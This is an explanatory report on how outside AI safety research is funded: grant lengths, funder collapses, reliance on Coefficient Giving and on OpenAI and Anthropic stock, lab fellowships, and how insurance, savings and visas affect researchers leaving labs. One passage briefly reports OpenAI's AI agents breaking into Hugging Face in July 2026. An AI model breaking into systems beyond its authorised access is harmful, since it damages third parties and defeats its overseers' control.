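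The selection committee may have picked scientists who were already about to try something new. The institute also gave its scientists generous research budgets, and they did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded researchers. The study is fairly good evidence for the combined effect of money, time and freedom, but it can't isolate the effect of longer funding.

Its relevance to AI safety also depends on how soon the research is needed. The two groups' output stayed similar for about three years after the appointments, and the institute's scientists pulled ahead only after four or five. A funder that expects AI to become extremely dangerous within three years would have less reason to provide such long-term funding. The scientists had also already run their own labs, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of giving five years of funding to someone who has never done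 research.

### When AI safety funders fail

The FTX Future Fund started in February 2022 with money from the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and hoped to give away at least $100 million that year. As FTX collapsed into bankruptcy in November, the fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. Anyone who had left a job or hired staff because of a promised grant had to look for money at the same time as the other grantees. Open Philanthropy invited some of them to apply for help.

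Grants that had already been paid were also at some risk, because FTX's bankruptcy administrators tried to recover some of the money. Effective Ventures, a group of charities, later agreed to pay back about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The renewal formula leaves out the risk that the funder itself collapses, which can happen even when a researcher's work is going well and renewal looks very likely.

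AI Safety Camp, a part-time online programme in which newcomers join a research project, has run since 2018. In January 2024 its organisers said that they were running that year's camp without funding and could not afford to run another. One former participant, who had gone on to work full time in AI safety research, donated €5,000 and said they would probably never have entered the field without the camp. Another guessed that the camp was about fifty times cheaper than MATS, a more selective training programme.

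Others suspected that funders had good reasons to refuse, and questioned the quality of the projects and of some of the organisers' writing. The organisers replied that they wanted to reach people whom selective programmes overlook, and that with more money they could have given project leaders more help. Donations kept the camp going, and it ran again in 2025. The testimonials come mostly from people the camp helped, so they are weak evidence of its average value, but they show that some careers began with a programme whose organisers had no secure income.

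A fund can also lose its administrator while it still has money. The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. The Meridian Institute, which ran the fund, announced its own closure in June 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the same four companies founded, took over, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The forum announced new grant recipients that December. It plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks, so researchers with broader programmes can't count on the fund for their next grant.

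### Small and large grants in 2026

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026 after nine years as a common source of first grants for people entering AI safety. EA Funds replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time team and accepts applications at any time. The change could make funding more reliable, since part-time grantmakers often struggle to answer quickly. But researchers who had built a record with the old fund now have to convince new people.

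The new fund also has little money so far. It started with about $1 million, enough for 40 grants of $25,000 or six of $150,000. The old fund gave away nearly $4 million in an average year. EA Funds is trying to raise more and thinks there are enough good projects for the new fund to spend several times its initial $1 million.

At the other extreme, Resolution received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. The base grant is about three times what the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in its entire existence. Confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation. NIH applicants who succeed on their first attempt typically wait 8 to 20 months for their money, according to Tham and colleagues.

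A job at Resolution spares a researcher most of the problems of a personal grant. Researchers there don't have to apply for funding every few months, and a late payment to the organisation is unlikely to interrupt their salaries. If a senior researcher costs $900,000 a year, the base grant would pay for 40 of them for three years, although Resolution also plans to spend heavily on computing.

Staff would still depend on one donor, because Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder at the start. Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it has results. Until it does, it is in the same position as the single-grant lab, though with much more money. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding it, dozens of people could lose their jobs at once and would have to look for work in a field where the same donor pays for many of the alternatives.

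### The case for short grants

Short grants let a fund try out people with no track record without spending much on each. Suppose a year of support costs $50,000 and a fund has $1.5 million. It could support ten people for three years each, or support 18 people for one year and then the best six for two more. If a third of applicants are good researchers and the fund can tell which ones after a year, the first approach supports three or four good researchers for three years, and the second supports six.

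The advantage shrinks if a year is too short to judge the work. A fund that has to decide in the ninth month may favor quick, safe projects, and Capecchi's third project might not have passed such a review. The example also assumes that the same people would apply either way. Someone with children or a good job may accept three years of funding but not one, and the fund would not know it had lost that applicant.

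EA Funds makes a related argument for small first grants. It expects most of its early-stage projects to achieve little and a few to achieve a great deal, and it says $25,000 can determine whether a pilot happens. Many large funders don't make grants that small. A researcher who uses one to produce a good first result can then apply for a longer grant, so short grants do less harm at the start of a career than as a permanent source of income.

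A fund can also keep using short grants to try researchers out while reducing the risk to them. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute did this by giving its scientists two years of reduced funding after a rejection. A smaller fund could pay for three more months, which on a $60,000 one-year grant would cost $15,000 for each researcher it turned down. If it renewed 60% of grants, the average cost per grant would rise by $6,000, or 10%. The fund could then try out about 9% fewer people with the same money, but those it rejected would have more time to find another grant before they had to take whatever job was available.

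## Where the money for safety work outside companies comes from

Independent safety research relies on a few very rich donors, and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gives far more than the others. The largest potential future funders are people and foundations that own stock in OpenAI or Anthropic. Funding for outside researchers may therefore come to depend on the success of the companies they examine. This is only partly true so far, because these shareholders have not yet sold or given away most of their shares.

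### The present funders

Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and bringing people into the field (Coefficient Giving, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*). In 2023 it spent about $46 million on AI safety (*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*). The two figures may cover different kinds of grant, so the real growth could be smaller. Across all its causes, it gave more than $1 billion in 2025 (Coefficient Giving, *2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026) and is on track to give $2 billion in 2026 (Smith, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, 2026). About half of the 2026 total is for global health charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends.

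The investor Jaan Tallinn is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which spent about $30 million on AI safety in 2023. Longview Philanthropy runs a pooled fund for donors who don't want to investigate organisations themselves. Its grantmakers can respond to urgent requests within days, according to Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*.

Governments also pay for some outside research. The UK AI Security Institute created the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for research on making AI systems behave as intended. It typically gives £50,000 to £1 million per project, and may add computing power and expert advice. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, about a fifth of the total. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence which projects the fund selects. This is believable because the institute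 already had a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals when the money arrived. Canada and Germany have put public money into LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer kinds of AI.

Some government programmes rely on the same donors. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, and Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of it.

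The *Overview* gives comparable 2023 figures for three charitable funders, which together spent about $80 million on AI safety. About 57% came from Open Philanthropy, about 37% from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and about $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. The comparison leaves out individual donors, most university funding and the labs' own teams, but it covers the main funders an independent researcher could have applied to.

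Coefficient has conceded that it holds "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and has urged other donors to correct its blind spots, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* The concentration has probably not eased since, because Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution, though partly conditional, is nearly as large as its total commitments to the field in 2024. A nonprofit would need 20 grants of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's median size, $100,000, to replace a lost $2 million grant from Coefficient.

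### Stock in OpenAI and Anthropic

The OpenAI Foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $220 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation, according to AI Coachella Valley (2026). One of the foundation's main areas is "AI resilience", which overlaps with work that Coefficient funds. The size of the stake is a poor guide to yearly safety spending, because the foundation also funds work on disease and can keep its shares for decades.

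*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three channels for money from Anthropic. The company has put 5% of its shares into the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a stake worth about $74 billion at the closing price on 23 November 2026. Employees have pledged stock worth about $23 billion at $95 a share, and Anthropic's match would add roughly $53 billion. The seven cofounders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the $83 offering price. The founders' pledges are the least certain, because Anthropic calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its filing.

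The Public Benefit Fund may do little for outside safety research. Anthropic explains in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it keeps its safety research in-house because that work also has commercial value. It suggests that the fund might instead help workers harmed by AI. According to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), Anthropic owns the fund, and Anthropic's board decides who receives the money until it approves a separate governance structure. The board may also add up to 2% of the company's shares to the fund each time the share price rises 50% above the last milestone, starting from the offering price. For the first addition, the shares would have to close above about $124.50 on at least 90 of 120 trading days.

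Anthropic's other recent gifts have also gone mostly to causes other than safety research. It pledged $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco area, with a food bank among the first recipients, and $150 million for a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI. In 2026 it also gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, but that money funds political work rather than research.

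| Funder | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $168 million in 2024 | AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $30 million in 2023 | AI safety |
| Transformative AI Fund | About $1 million at its start in 2026 | Work on AI, mostly small grants |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million in total | Alignment research |
| OpenAI Foundation | Stake of about $220 billion | All its causes |
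| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Stake of about $74 billion | Any public benefit the board chooses |
| Anthropic employees | About $23 billion pledged, plus $53 billion in matches | Charities the employees choose |
| Anthropic cofounders | About $112 billion pledged | Not decided |

Even a small share of this wealth would substantially increase funding for AI safety. Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in charitable assets. If the owners spent 10% a year and gave 1% of that to AI safety, the field would get $370 million a year, more than twice what Coefficient committed in 2024. The 1% is only an illustration, and OpenAI's share of the estimate depends on a listing that was still planned when Smith reported it in September.

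### How Anthropic matches its employees' donations

Anthropic gives three shares for each share that longer-serving employees pledge, and one share for each that newer employees pledge. Canelakes takes these ratios from plan documents that Anthropic filed with its listing papers. The evidence for the limits on how much stock qualifies is weaker. In 2022, Anthropic's job advertisements offered the three-for-one match on up to half of an employee's equity grant. People who joined in 2025 or later reportedly get the one-for-one match on up to a quarter, while earlier staff kept the terms they had pledged under.

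A donation reaches a safety nonprofit in several steps:

1. The employee pledges some of their stock.
2. Anthropic matches it with Class N shares, which carry no votes, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026).
3. The shares go to a charity or a donor-advised fund, an account for money that the donor has given up for good but can direct to particular charities later.
4. The charity or fund sells the shares once the lock-up allows it.
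5. If the money is in a donor-advised fund, the donor recommends a grant to a nonprofit, which can then spend it on salaries.

The last step can take years, because the law doesn't require donor-advised funds to pay out anything in a given year.

Suppose an early employee and a later one each have 40,000 shares and pledge as much as Anthropic will match. The table uses the 23 November price of $87.64.

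| | Early employee | Later employee |
|---|---|---|
| Shares pledged | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Shares Anthropic adds | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| Total for charity | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Value for charity | $7.0 million | $1.75 million |
| Value of shares the employee keeps | $1.75 million | $2.6 million |
| Value for charity after an 80% fall | $1.4 million | $350,000 |

As a rule of thumb, an employee costs a nonprofit twice their salary, so the early employee's $7 million would fund about 17 researchers earning $200,000 each for one year.

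About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the matching program. The estimated matches are 2.3 times the estimated pledges, so if every pledge is matched at either three to one or one to one, about two-thirds of the pledged stock belongs to people on the older three-to-one terms. A few hundred early employees may therefore control much of the money, and their opinions about safety research will matter more than those of the thousands who joined later.

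The match also strengthens the incentive to stay for employees who plan to donate their stock. Suppose an early employee has $1 million of unvested stock and plans to give half of it away. If they stay until it vests, they keep $500,000 and charities get $2 million. If they resign first, they lose the stock, and charities presumably lose both the gift and the match. An employee who cares little about their own wealth might stay another year to get $2 million to good causes. Ordinary stock has this effect on people who want to give it away, but the match makes it up to four times as strong.

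### From share price to salary

The investigation of an OpenAI security incident shows why critics worry about the source of safety funding. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI brought in two outside groups to analyse the breach. One of them, Redwood Research, had received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that such outside capacity "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that it depends on how much frontier AI companies are worth.

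When Anthropic's share price falls, its employees' pledges lose value, so the employees can give less to nonprofits, and the nonprofits can pay fewer researchers. But because of delays and other sources of money, a fall in the price may take a long time to affect anyone's salary, if it does at all.

Chip stocks lost about a quarter of their value over October and November 2026, and Anthropic listed during the slump. The Public Benefit Fund, the employees' pledges and the matches were worth about $156 billion at $95 a share, about where the stock traded early in its debut, and about $144 billion at the $87.64 close on 23 November. The $12 billion drop is about 70 times what Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2024, but it could hardly have affected safety salaries that autumn because most of the employees' shares were still under lock-up.

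Coefficient didn't cut back either. On 30 November it and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, promised another $3.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations. The money is for global health, but the reason for the increase also matters for safety research. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, says the two funders are spending faster because they expect much more charitable money in the coming years, from Good Ventures and from others. ABC News reports that at a public discussion in late July, Berger gave a similar reason for wanting Coefficient to grow. Share prices can therefore affect grants long before anyone sells a share, by changing how much money funders expect. A two-month fall evidently didn't change those expectations, but a long one might.

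Donors can make their giving less dependent on Anthropic's share price by selling early. In February 2026 Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, and a later fall in the price would not reduce whatever they gave from the proceeds. A donor-advised fund is also much less exposed if it sells its Anthropic shares and buys a broad mix of investments. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, which reduces their conflict of interest. But if the nonprofit still holds the shares, its future grants depend on Anthropic's share price.

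Older fortunes may offer less protection than they seem to. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are heavily invested in AI. Chen also asked roughly five people with relevant knowledge how likely the leading labs were to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One reported getting an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's own model, and said their own guess would have been higher. These are guesses, but a 10% risk of losing most of its income would worry any nonprofit signing long contracts.

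One of Chen's respondents suggested that a crash might also make safety funding less urgent, because it would probably slow AI progress. But researchers would still need jobs, and companies would still be running the models they had already built.

Safety salaries in 2026 come mostly from older fortunes and earlier commitments, so AI valuations do little to explain them. Valuations matter much more for growth. A nonprofit that doubles its staff in 2027 because it expects gifts from Anthropic employees would have good reason to watch the company's share price. Even then, a fall in the price would be less sudden than the collapse of FTX, which put donations already paid at risk. Jeff Kaufman, who works at a biosecurity nonprofit, points out that bankruptcy administrators would have no similar reason to reclaim gifts of honestly earned Anthropic stock.

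### Fellowships that labs pay for

Labs also pay outside researchers directly. The first OpenAI Safety Fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Fellows get a stipend, technical support and access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI expects them to produce work such as a paper, benchmark or dataset, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research*. The Anthropic Fellows Program provides funding, mentors and computing power for work on alignment, interpretability and security, and its fellows usually publish their results.

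These programmes let researchers run large experiments that a personal grant often can't cover. But fellows typically have no direct authority over product releases, and OpenAI has not explained how their findings would affect its decisions. A fellow who needs a company's models for a long project may also have to stay on good terms with the company after the stipend ends.

Like researchers on six-month grants, fellows have to start looking early for their next position. The sponsoring company is well placed to offer one because it has seen their work, they already know its tools, and it can pay them in stock. A fellowship can therefore serve as a long job interview, even if the company also sincerely wants to support independent research.

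Knowing what share of fellows the sponsor later hires would help, but it wouldn't settle whether the programme draws people away from independent work. Suppose a lab hires 8 of its 20 fellows. Independent safety research has lost eight people if all of them would otherwise have joined nonprofits, but nobody if they would have stayed in ordinary software jobs. In the second case, the lab's safety team may have gained eight. A better test would compare where fellows and applicants who narrowly missed a place were working two years later.

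### Topics, criticism and staff

There is good evidence that funders influence which topics researchers study. OpenAI's fellowship gave priority to research on the oversight of AI agents and on the most severe forms of misuse, and Coefficient acknowledges that it has had an outsized influence on the field's research agenda. Some of this influence is inherent in grantmaking. It would be harmful if useful topics went unfunded because they were inconvenient for donors, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

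Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because it serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient could also have refused because it disagreed with her strategy, though its personal ties to Anthropic are close. Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. He has argued for safety measures that companies can adopt without slowing down. Donors who agree with him may see little value in funding a campaign to stop AI development, whether or not they are also protecting their stock.

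Shared beliefs could narrow what the field studies, even without pressure from donors. Transformer reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026. Many of the nonprofits that examine Anthropic employ people with a similar outlook. If both groups overlook the same danger, more money from the employees to the nonprofits won't help anyone find it. The Alignment Project may be less prone to this problem because it funds work in fields as different as economics, cognitive science and cryptography.

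Fear of losing money could also make nonprofits reluctant to criticise AI companies. The concern is reasonable, especially as Anthropic's safety policy recommends independent reviewers and Karnofsky has said that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that do such reviews. A critical report could offend donors who work at the company, which threatens the nonprofit's next annual budget more directly than the report's effect on the share price. That effect would rarely be large enough to matter to the nonprofit.

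So far this is mostly a prediction. There is no well-documented case of a safety nonprofit softening its findings to please a donor, though such cases would be hard to detect because there is no record of a report that was never written. Transformer is at least one small counterexample, since it depends mainly on Coefficient for funding and still published these criticisms of it.

Nonprofits differ in how they handle money from AI companies and their employees. METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and says it is usually stricter in practice. Epoch AI accepts money from large labs. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from lab employees when Transformer looked into this. A strict policy protects a nonprofit's reputation but makes it more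 dependent on the few large donors whose money it can still accept.

Independent groups do lose staff to richer organisations, but it is much less clear that funding from AI wealth is the cause. Berger says government AI institutes have struggled to keep people. The OpenAI Foundation hired one of his colleagues, Jacob Trefethen, to lead its work on disease. Three of the Anthropic employees who registered for the San Francisco conference were recruiters. But the labs' pay would attract researchers whether or not lab employees gave to charity. Larger donations might even help nonprofits keep their staff, if the nonprofits spent some of the money on higher salaries and longer contracts.

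## How benefits, savings and visas affect the decision to leave a secure job

A researcher who leaves a frontier lab to start a safety nonprofit or live on a grant gives up the lab's health insurance as well as its pay. A foreign researcher may also lose the right to stay in the country, and the old job may be gone if the new project fails. Nobody has measured how many safety researchers these losses deter. The closest evidence comes from France and Canada, where more people started businesses once they had less to lose if they failed. Most of these founders had much less money than lab staff do, so the results apply better to a postdoc or a career-changer than to someone with millions of dollars in stock.

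### How a safety net changes who takes the risk

Suppose someone has a secure job that pays J a year and is considering a risky project. The project succeeds with probability p, in which case they earn S a year. Otherwise they end up with F. If they care only about average income, they will try the project when

pS + (1 − p)F > J

which is the same as

p > (J − F) / (S − F)

Suppose a researcher earns $80,000 in a secure job and would earn $150,000 if a new project succeeded, but only $20,000 if it failed. The project needs at least a 46% chance of success to match the job's pay on average. A safety net that raises the income after failure to $50,000 lowers the required chance to 30%, and one that raises it to $75,000 lowers it to 7%. The people persuaded to leave by the safety net therefore have a lower chance of success than those who would have left without it, and a very generous net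 attracts projects that almost always fail.

But this assumes that people know their chances of success and differ only in those chances. Many founders can't tell whether an idea is good until they have worked on it for some months. Two people with equally good ideas may differ in their savings or in how much they dislike risk. A safety net then mostly brings in people who are cautious or have little money, and their projects may be as good as anyone's.

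In the model in *Can Unemployment Insurance Spur Entrepreneurial Activity?* (Hombert, Schoar and colleagues, 2020), the effect of protecting founders against failure depends on how much they differ in ability. If they differ a lot, protection adds few new firms and lowers their average quality. If they are fairly similar, it adds many firms and does little harm to quality. The paper calls the pessimistic account the selection view and the optimistic one the experimentation view.

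It isn't obvious which case AI safety resembles. Funders expect a few early projects to produce most of the value, but that could happen because talent is rare or because success is mostly luck.

### French founders keep their unemployment benefits

Until 2001, unemployed people in France lost their remaining benefits if they started a business, even if it soon failed. A reform agreed that year let them keep their right to those benefits for up to three years. While the business was running, the unemployment agency topped up the founder's income to the level of their benefits. Someone entitled to €1,200 a month whose business earned €500 received another €700, and the payments stopped once the business earned more than €1,200. The reform therefore helped only people who were unsure their business would do well.

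The French economy slowed in 2002, just as local agencies began to advertise the new rules, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading. Hombert and colleagues instead compared 290 industries. Unemployed people tend to start one-person businesses, so the reform should have mattered most in industries where such businesses were already common among new firms. In the quarter of industries where they were most common, the number of new firms rose by 12 to 14 percentage points more than in the quarter where they were least common. By a cautious estimate, the reform created about 1,000 additional firms a month.

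The increase was also largest in industries where the share of formerly unemployed founders had grown most, which a general recovery would not explain.

The firms started after the reform seemed about as good as earlier ones. Normally, about a quarter of new firms hired someone within two years and 16% closed. Neither figure changed measurably more in the industries most exposed to the reform than in others. Founders in the most exposed industries were also no less educated than before, and no less likely to plan to hire.

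This supports the experimentation view, but less firmly than it first appears. The reform accounted for only about one in eight new firms in the most exposed industries, so the average would have changed very little even if these additional firms were weak. Hombert and colleagues estimate that the additional firms were about seven percentage points less likely to hire than the others, a difference that could be chance but, given the margin of error, could also be as large as 15 points. On the other hand, the additional firms seem to have closed less often, with 10% closing within two years compared with 17% of the others.

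Employment growth at existing small firms fell by two to three percentage points, which offset nearly all the jobs that the new firms created. The economy still gained, because workers at the new firms produced about €7,000 more a year than workers at the firms they displaced. Similarly, if several new AI safety nonprofits compete for the same few experienced researchers, counting the new organisations could exaggerate the increase in research.

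### Canadian mothers get a longer right to return

*Does Career Risk Deter Potential Entrepreneurs?* (Gottlieb, Townsend and Xu, 2016) studied people who still had jobs, which makes them more like researchers at a lab than the French founders were, who had already lost theirs.

Canadian law gives new mothers the right to go back to their old job after maternity leave. A reform extended that right from an average of about 30 weeks to about 52 for births on or after 31 December 2000. Parents can't control birth dates very precisely, so mothers on either side of the cutoff should be alike. The data fit this, with no jump in births at the cutoff and no difference in the parents' age, education or ethnicity.

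Gottlieb and colleagues used census records on about 86,600 parents whose first child was born within 60 days of the cutoff. They measured the share who got most of their income from self-employment in 2006, more than five years later. To remove the effects of anything else that might have changed at the new year, they subtracted any jump in that share among fathers from the jump among mothers.

The longer leave raised self-employment among mothers by 1.9 percentage points, and the version of the study published in 2022 gives the same figure. That is a 45% increase over the usual rate, but the margin of error runs from 11% to 80%, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

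Many of the additional businesses were substantial. The reform increased the number of mothers who ran incorporated companies, employed other people and earned more than the typical founder. It had no measurable effect on unincorporated or one-person businesses. But the census would have missed weak businesses that closed before 2006, and in most comparisons the difference between the effects on stronger and weaker businesses could be due to chance. The longer leave seems to have produced some substantial businesses, but these findings don't establish that it improved the average quality of new businesses.

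The reform also extended the period in which mothers received benefits, which replaced 55% of their pay up to C$413 a week. In Quebec, which already protected mothers' jobs for 70 weeks, only the benefit period changed, and self-employment did not measurably increase. Longer benefits were evidently not enough without a longer right to return. No province extended only the right to return, so it is unknown whether that would have been enough by itself.

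Two other results help in judging how far the study applies to AI safety. The effect appeared in industries where a business costs little to start but often fails, which is where a cheap trial is most useful. A policy project or a small theoretical research programme fits that description, but a project that must train large models does not. The effect was also concentrated among women from industries where workers who tried self-employment and then came back earned less than those who had stayed.

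It is unclear whether AI researchers face such a penalty. Labs compete hard for people who can train large models, and a year at a respected nonprofit might even help a safety researcher's career. But methods change quickly, and someone who spends two years without access to the newest models may fall behind. A guaranteed job would be most valuable to researchers with ordinary records, who can't count on a lab rehiring them.

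### Staying in a job for the health insurance

Most working-age Americans get health insurance through an employer. Economists call it "job lock" when people stay in a job to keep a benefit tied to their employer, and health insurance is the benefit they have studied most.

People with high medical costs have the most to lose by giving up good insurance, but illness can also make them reluctant to change jobs for other reasons. Madrian (1994), in *Employment-based Health Insurance and Job Mobility*, therefore compared people with high and low medical costs both among workers with employer insurance and among workers without it. If illness alone kept people in their jobs, it should have had the same effect in both groups. Using a 1987 national survey, Madrian estimated that job lock, or staying in a job to keep its insurance, reduced voluntary departures among insured workers from 16% to 12%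 a year.

Laws that let people temporarily keep a former employer's health plan had a smaller effect, raising job turnover by 10%, according to *Job lock*, a summary of a research review by Gruber and Madrian. This makes sense because people who left still had to pay the plan's high cost themselves.

Many job changers move to another employer that also offers insurance, but a researcher who moves to a personal grant is more like someone starting a business, who has to find their own insurance. In *Is employer-based health insurance a barrier to entrepreneurship?*, Fairlie, Kapur and Gates (2011) studied American men around their 65th birthday, when nearly everyone qualifies for Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people.

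In data from 1996 to 2006, 24.6% of working men owned a business in the two months before they turned 65, and 28.0% did in the two months after. After adjusting for age, education, industry and other characteristics, the increase was 3.1 percentage points, or about 13% of the average rate of business ownership. Around other birthdays between 55 and 75, there was essentially no change on average. Men also didn't suddenly retire or cut their hours at 65, so neither explains the increase.

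The estimate is barely statistically significant, and it covers men near the end of their careers. Some of them may have planned a business for years and waited a few months for Medicare, much as employees wait for stock to vest. In that case, insurance would have affected when they left more than whether they left.

Fairlie and colleagues found supporting evidence among younger workers, whose need for health care discouraged them more from starting businesses if they couldn't get insurance through a spouse. But some earlier studies had found that the insurance system reduced business creation by as much as 25%, while others had found no reliable effect.

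The Affordable Care Act, which took full effect in 2014, should have weakened job lock because it created marketplaces where individuals can buy insurance and insurers cannot refuse people who are already ill. *Entrepreneurship Lock and the Demand for Health Insurance* (Blume-Kohout, 2024) studied adults aged 30 to 64 who had no other source of coverage and had a condition for which insurers could previously have turned them down. The law raised self-employment in this group by 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points in 2015 and 2016. The increase disappeared in 2017 and 2018, when people became less sure that the marketplaces would survive. People may need to trust that their insurance will last before they will leave a job.

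The law seems to have changed little for workers in general. *Job Lock is Still Here*, an economist's summary of a study he co-wrote, reports that people without employer insurance were still 25 to 45% more likely to switch jobs than those with it. Job lock may even have grown after the law passed. However, people with employer insurance also tend to have better jobs, which may explain part of the gap.

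### Insurance for an independent researcher in 2026

An American researcher who leaves a lab for a personal grant has several ways to stay insured.

| Source of insurance | Who can use it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Former employer's plan | Most people who leave an insured job | They pay 102% of the full premium, usually for up to 18 months |
| Spouse's or partner's employer | People whose partner has a suitable plan | The partner then has to stay in that job |
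| A parent's plan | People under 26 | Ends at 26 |
| Marketplace plan with a tax credit | People with low or middle incomes | High deductibles, and the credit falls as income rises |
| Marketplace plan at full price | Anyone else without other coverage | The full premium, which rises with age |
| Medicaid | People with very low incomes | Rules vary by state |
| A nonprofit's staff plan | Researchers whom a nonprofit employs | The nonprofit has to put them on its payroll |

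Staying on a former employer's health plan is the easiest choice for someone in the middle of medical treatment, because they can keep the same doctors. It is also expensive, since the employer no longer pays its share. Fairlie and colleagues put the cost at $1,111 a month for a family in 2009, and few eligible people bought the coverage.

Marketplace insurance became less attractive at the start of 2026, when enhanced tax credits from the pandemic years expired. *What We Know So Far About 2026 ACA Marketplace Enrollment* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, finds that the average monthly payment rose from $113 to $178. The average deductible, the amount patients pay before most of their insurance begins, rose by more than $1,000 to $3,786. The payment would have risen more if many people had not switched to cheaper plans with higher deductibles.

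A typical grant puts a researcher's income close to the cutoff for health insurance tax credits. For 2026 coverage, a single person with an income above $62,600 gets no credit, according to KFF's *Premium Payments if Enhanced Premium Tax Credits Expire*. Under the old rules, someone earning $65,000 would have paid at most 8.5% of their income for a standard plan, or about $460 a month. Now they pay the full price, which could be much more for an older researcher. Sign-ups among people just above the cutoff fell by 44% in a year.

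The credit depends on income over the whole calendar year, so the date someone leaves a well-paid job can affect whether they qualify. A researcher who earns $400,000 a year at a lab and resigns at the end of June has already earned $200,000 and will get no credit that year, even if they earn nothing in the second half. Someone who leaves at the end of December and then lives on a $60,000 grant might get one for the following year.

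Marketplace premiums are due to rise again in 2027, by 13% on average, according to KFF's *What to Expect During 2027 Open Enrollment*. KFF's *9 Things to Watch for the 2027 ACA Open Enrollment Period* (2026) adds that some groups will face new eligibility requirements. A funder that wants its grants to be worth the same each year would have to increase them to cover the higher premiums.

Insurance is a small part of the decision for most lab researchers. A plan that costs $10,000 a year is about 1% of a mid-level OpenAI researcher's total compensation, but it would take a sixth of a $60,000 grant. It therefore matters far more to people who already live on grants or are considering leaving an ordinary job. Insurance also matters at any income to researchers who have a serious illness or a sick child, because they may depend on particular doctors whom a new plan doesn't cover.

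### What savings change

People with enough savings already have the kind of protection against lost income that the French reform gave people. The reform worked by providing that protection, not by helping people borrow, since new firms in the most affected industries took on no more bank debt than before.

A hypothetical public benefit of $2,000 a month for people who leave a job to do independent research would matter more to those with little savings. A postdoc with $15,000 in savings who spends $4,000 a month could last less than four months without income, and the benefit would double that time. It would make no practical difference to a former lab employee with $2 million who spends $8,000 a month, because they could already live for about 20 years without working.

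Studies of sudden gains in wealth suggest that having more money encourages people to work for themselves. Gottlieb and colleagues cite research in which a 36% rise in house prices made people 24% more likely to start a business. But rising house prices also make it easier to borrow, and most safety researchers don't need a loan.

Cash payments are a cleaner test. Bellon and co-authors (2021) studied Americans who received payments for oil and gas drilling on land in Texas. Large payments led more people to set up businesses but not to become self-employed, though people who were already self-employed stayed so for longer. If researchers behave similarly, selling company stock might help some of them found organisations and help independent researchers carry on between grants, without causing many lab employees to start working alone. But researchers who consider their employer's work dangerous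 may respond more strongly, because they have a reason to leave that the landowners did not.

The main financial obstacle for lab staff is the unvested stock they would forfeit by leaving, and neither savings nor public benefits remove it. A safety net reduces the financial loss if a new venture fails, but a researcher who leaves $1.2 million of unvested stock behind loses it even if their nonprofit flourishes. A guarantee of their old job wouldn't restore the stock unless the lab also let it keep vesting. The French and Canadian reforms are therefore weak evidence about people with large unvested grants, but much better evidence about people who have little to forfeit and fear ending up with no job.

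### Visas

Savings can pay for insurance and rent, but they don't usually give a foreign researcher permission to work. The main American visa for skilled workers, the H-1B, is tied to one employer. Someone who leaves that employer generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, switch visas or leave the country. A personal grant has no employer behind it, so it normally can't support an H-1B. A researcher on this visa may have to choose between a lab and a nonprofit that will sponsor them, even if they have enough money to work alone for years.

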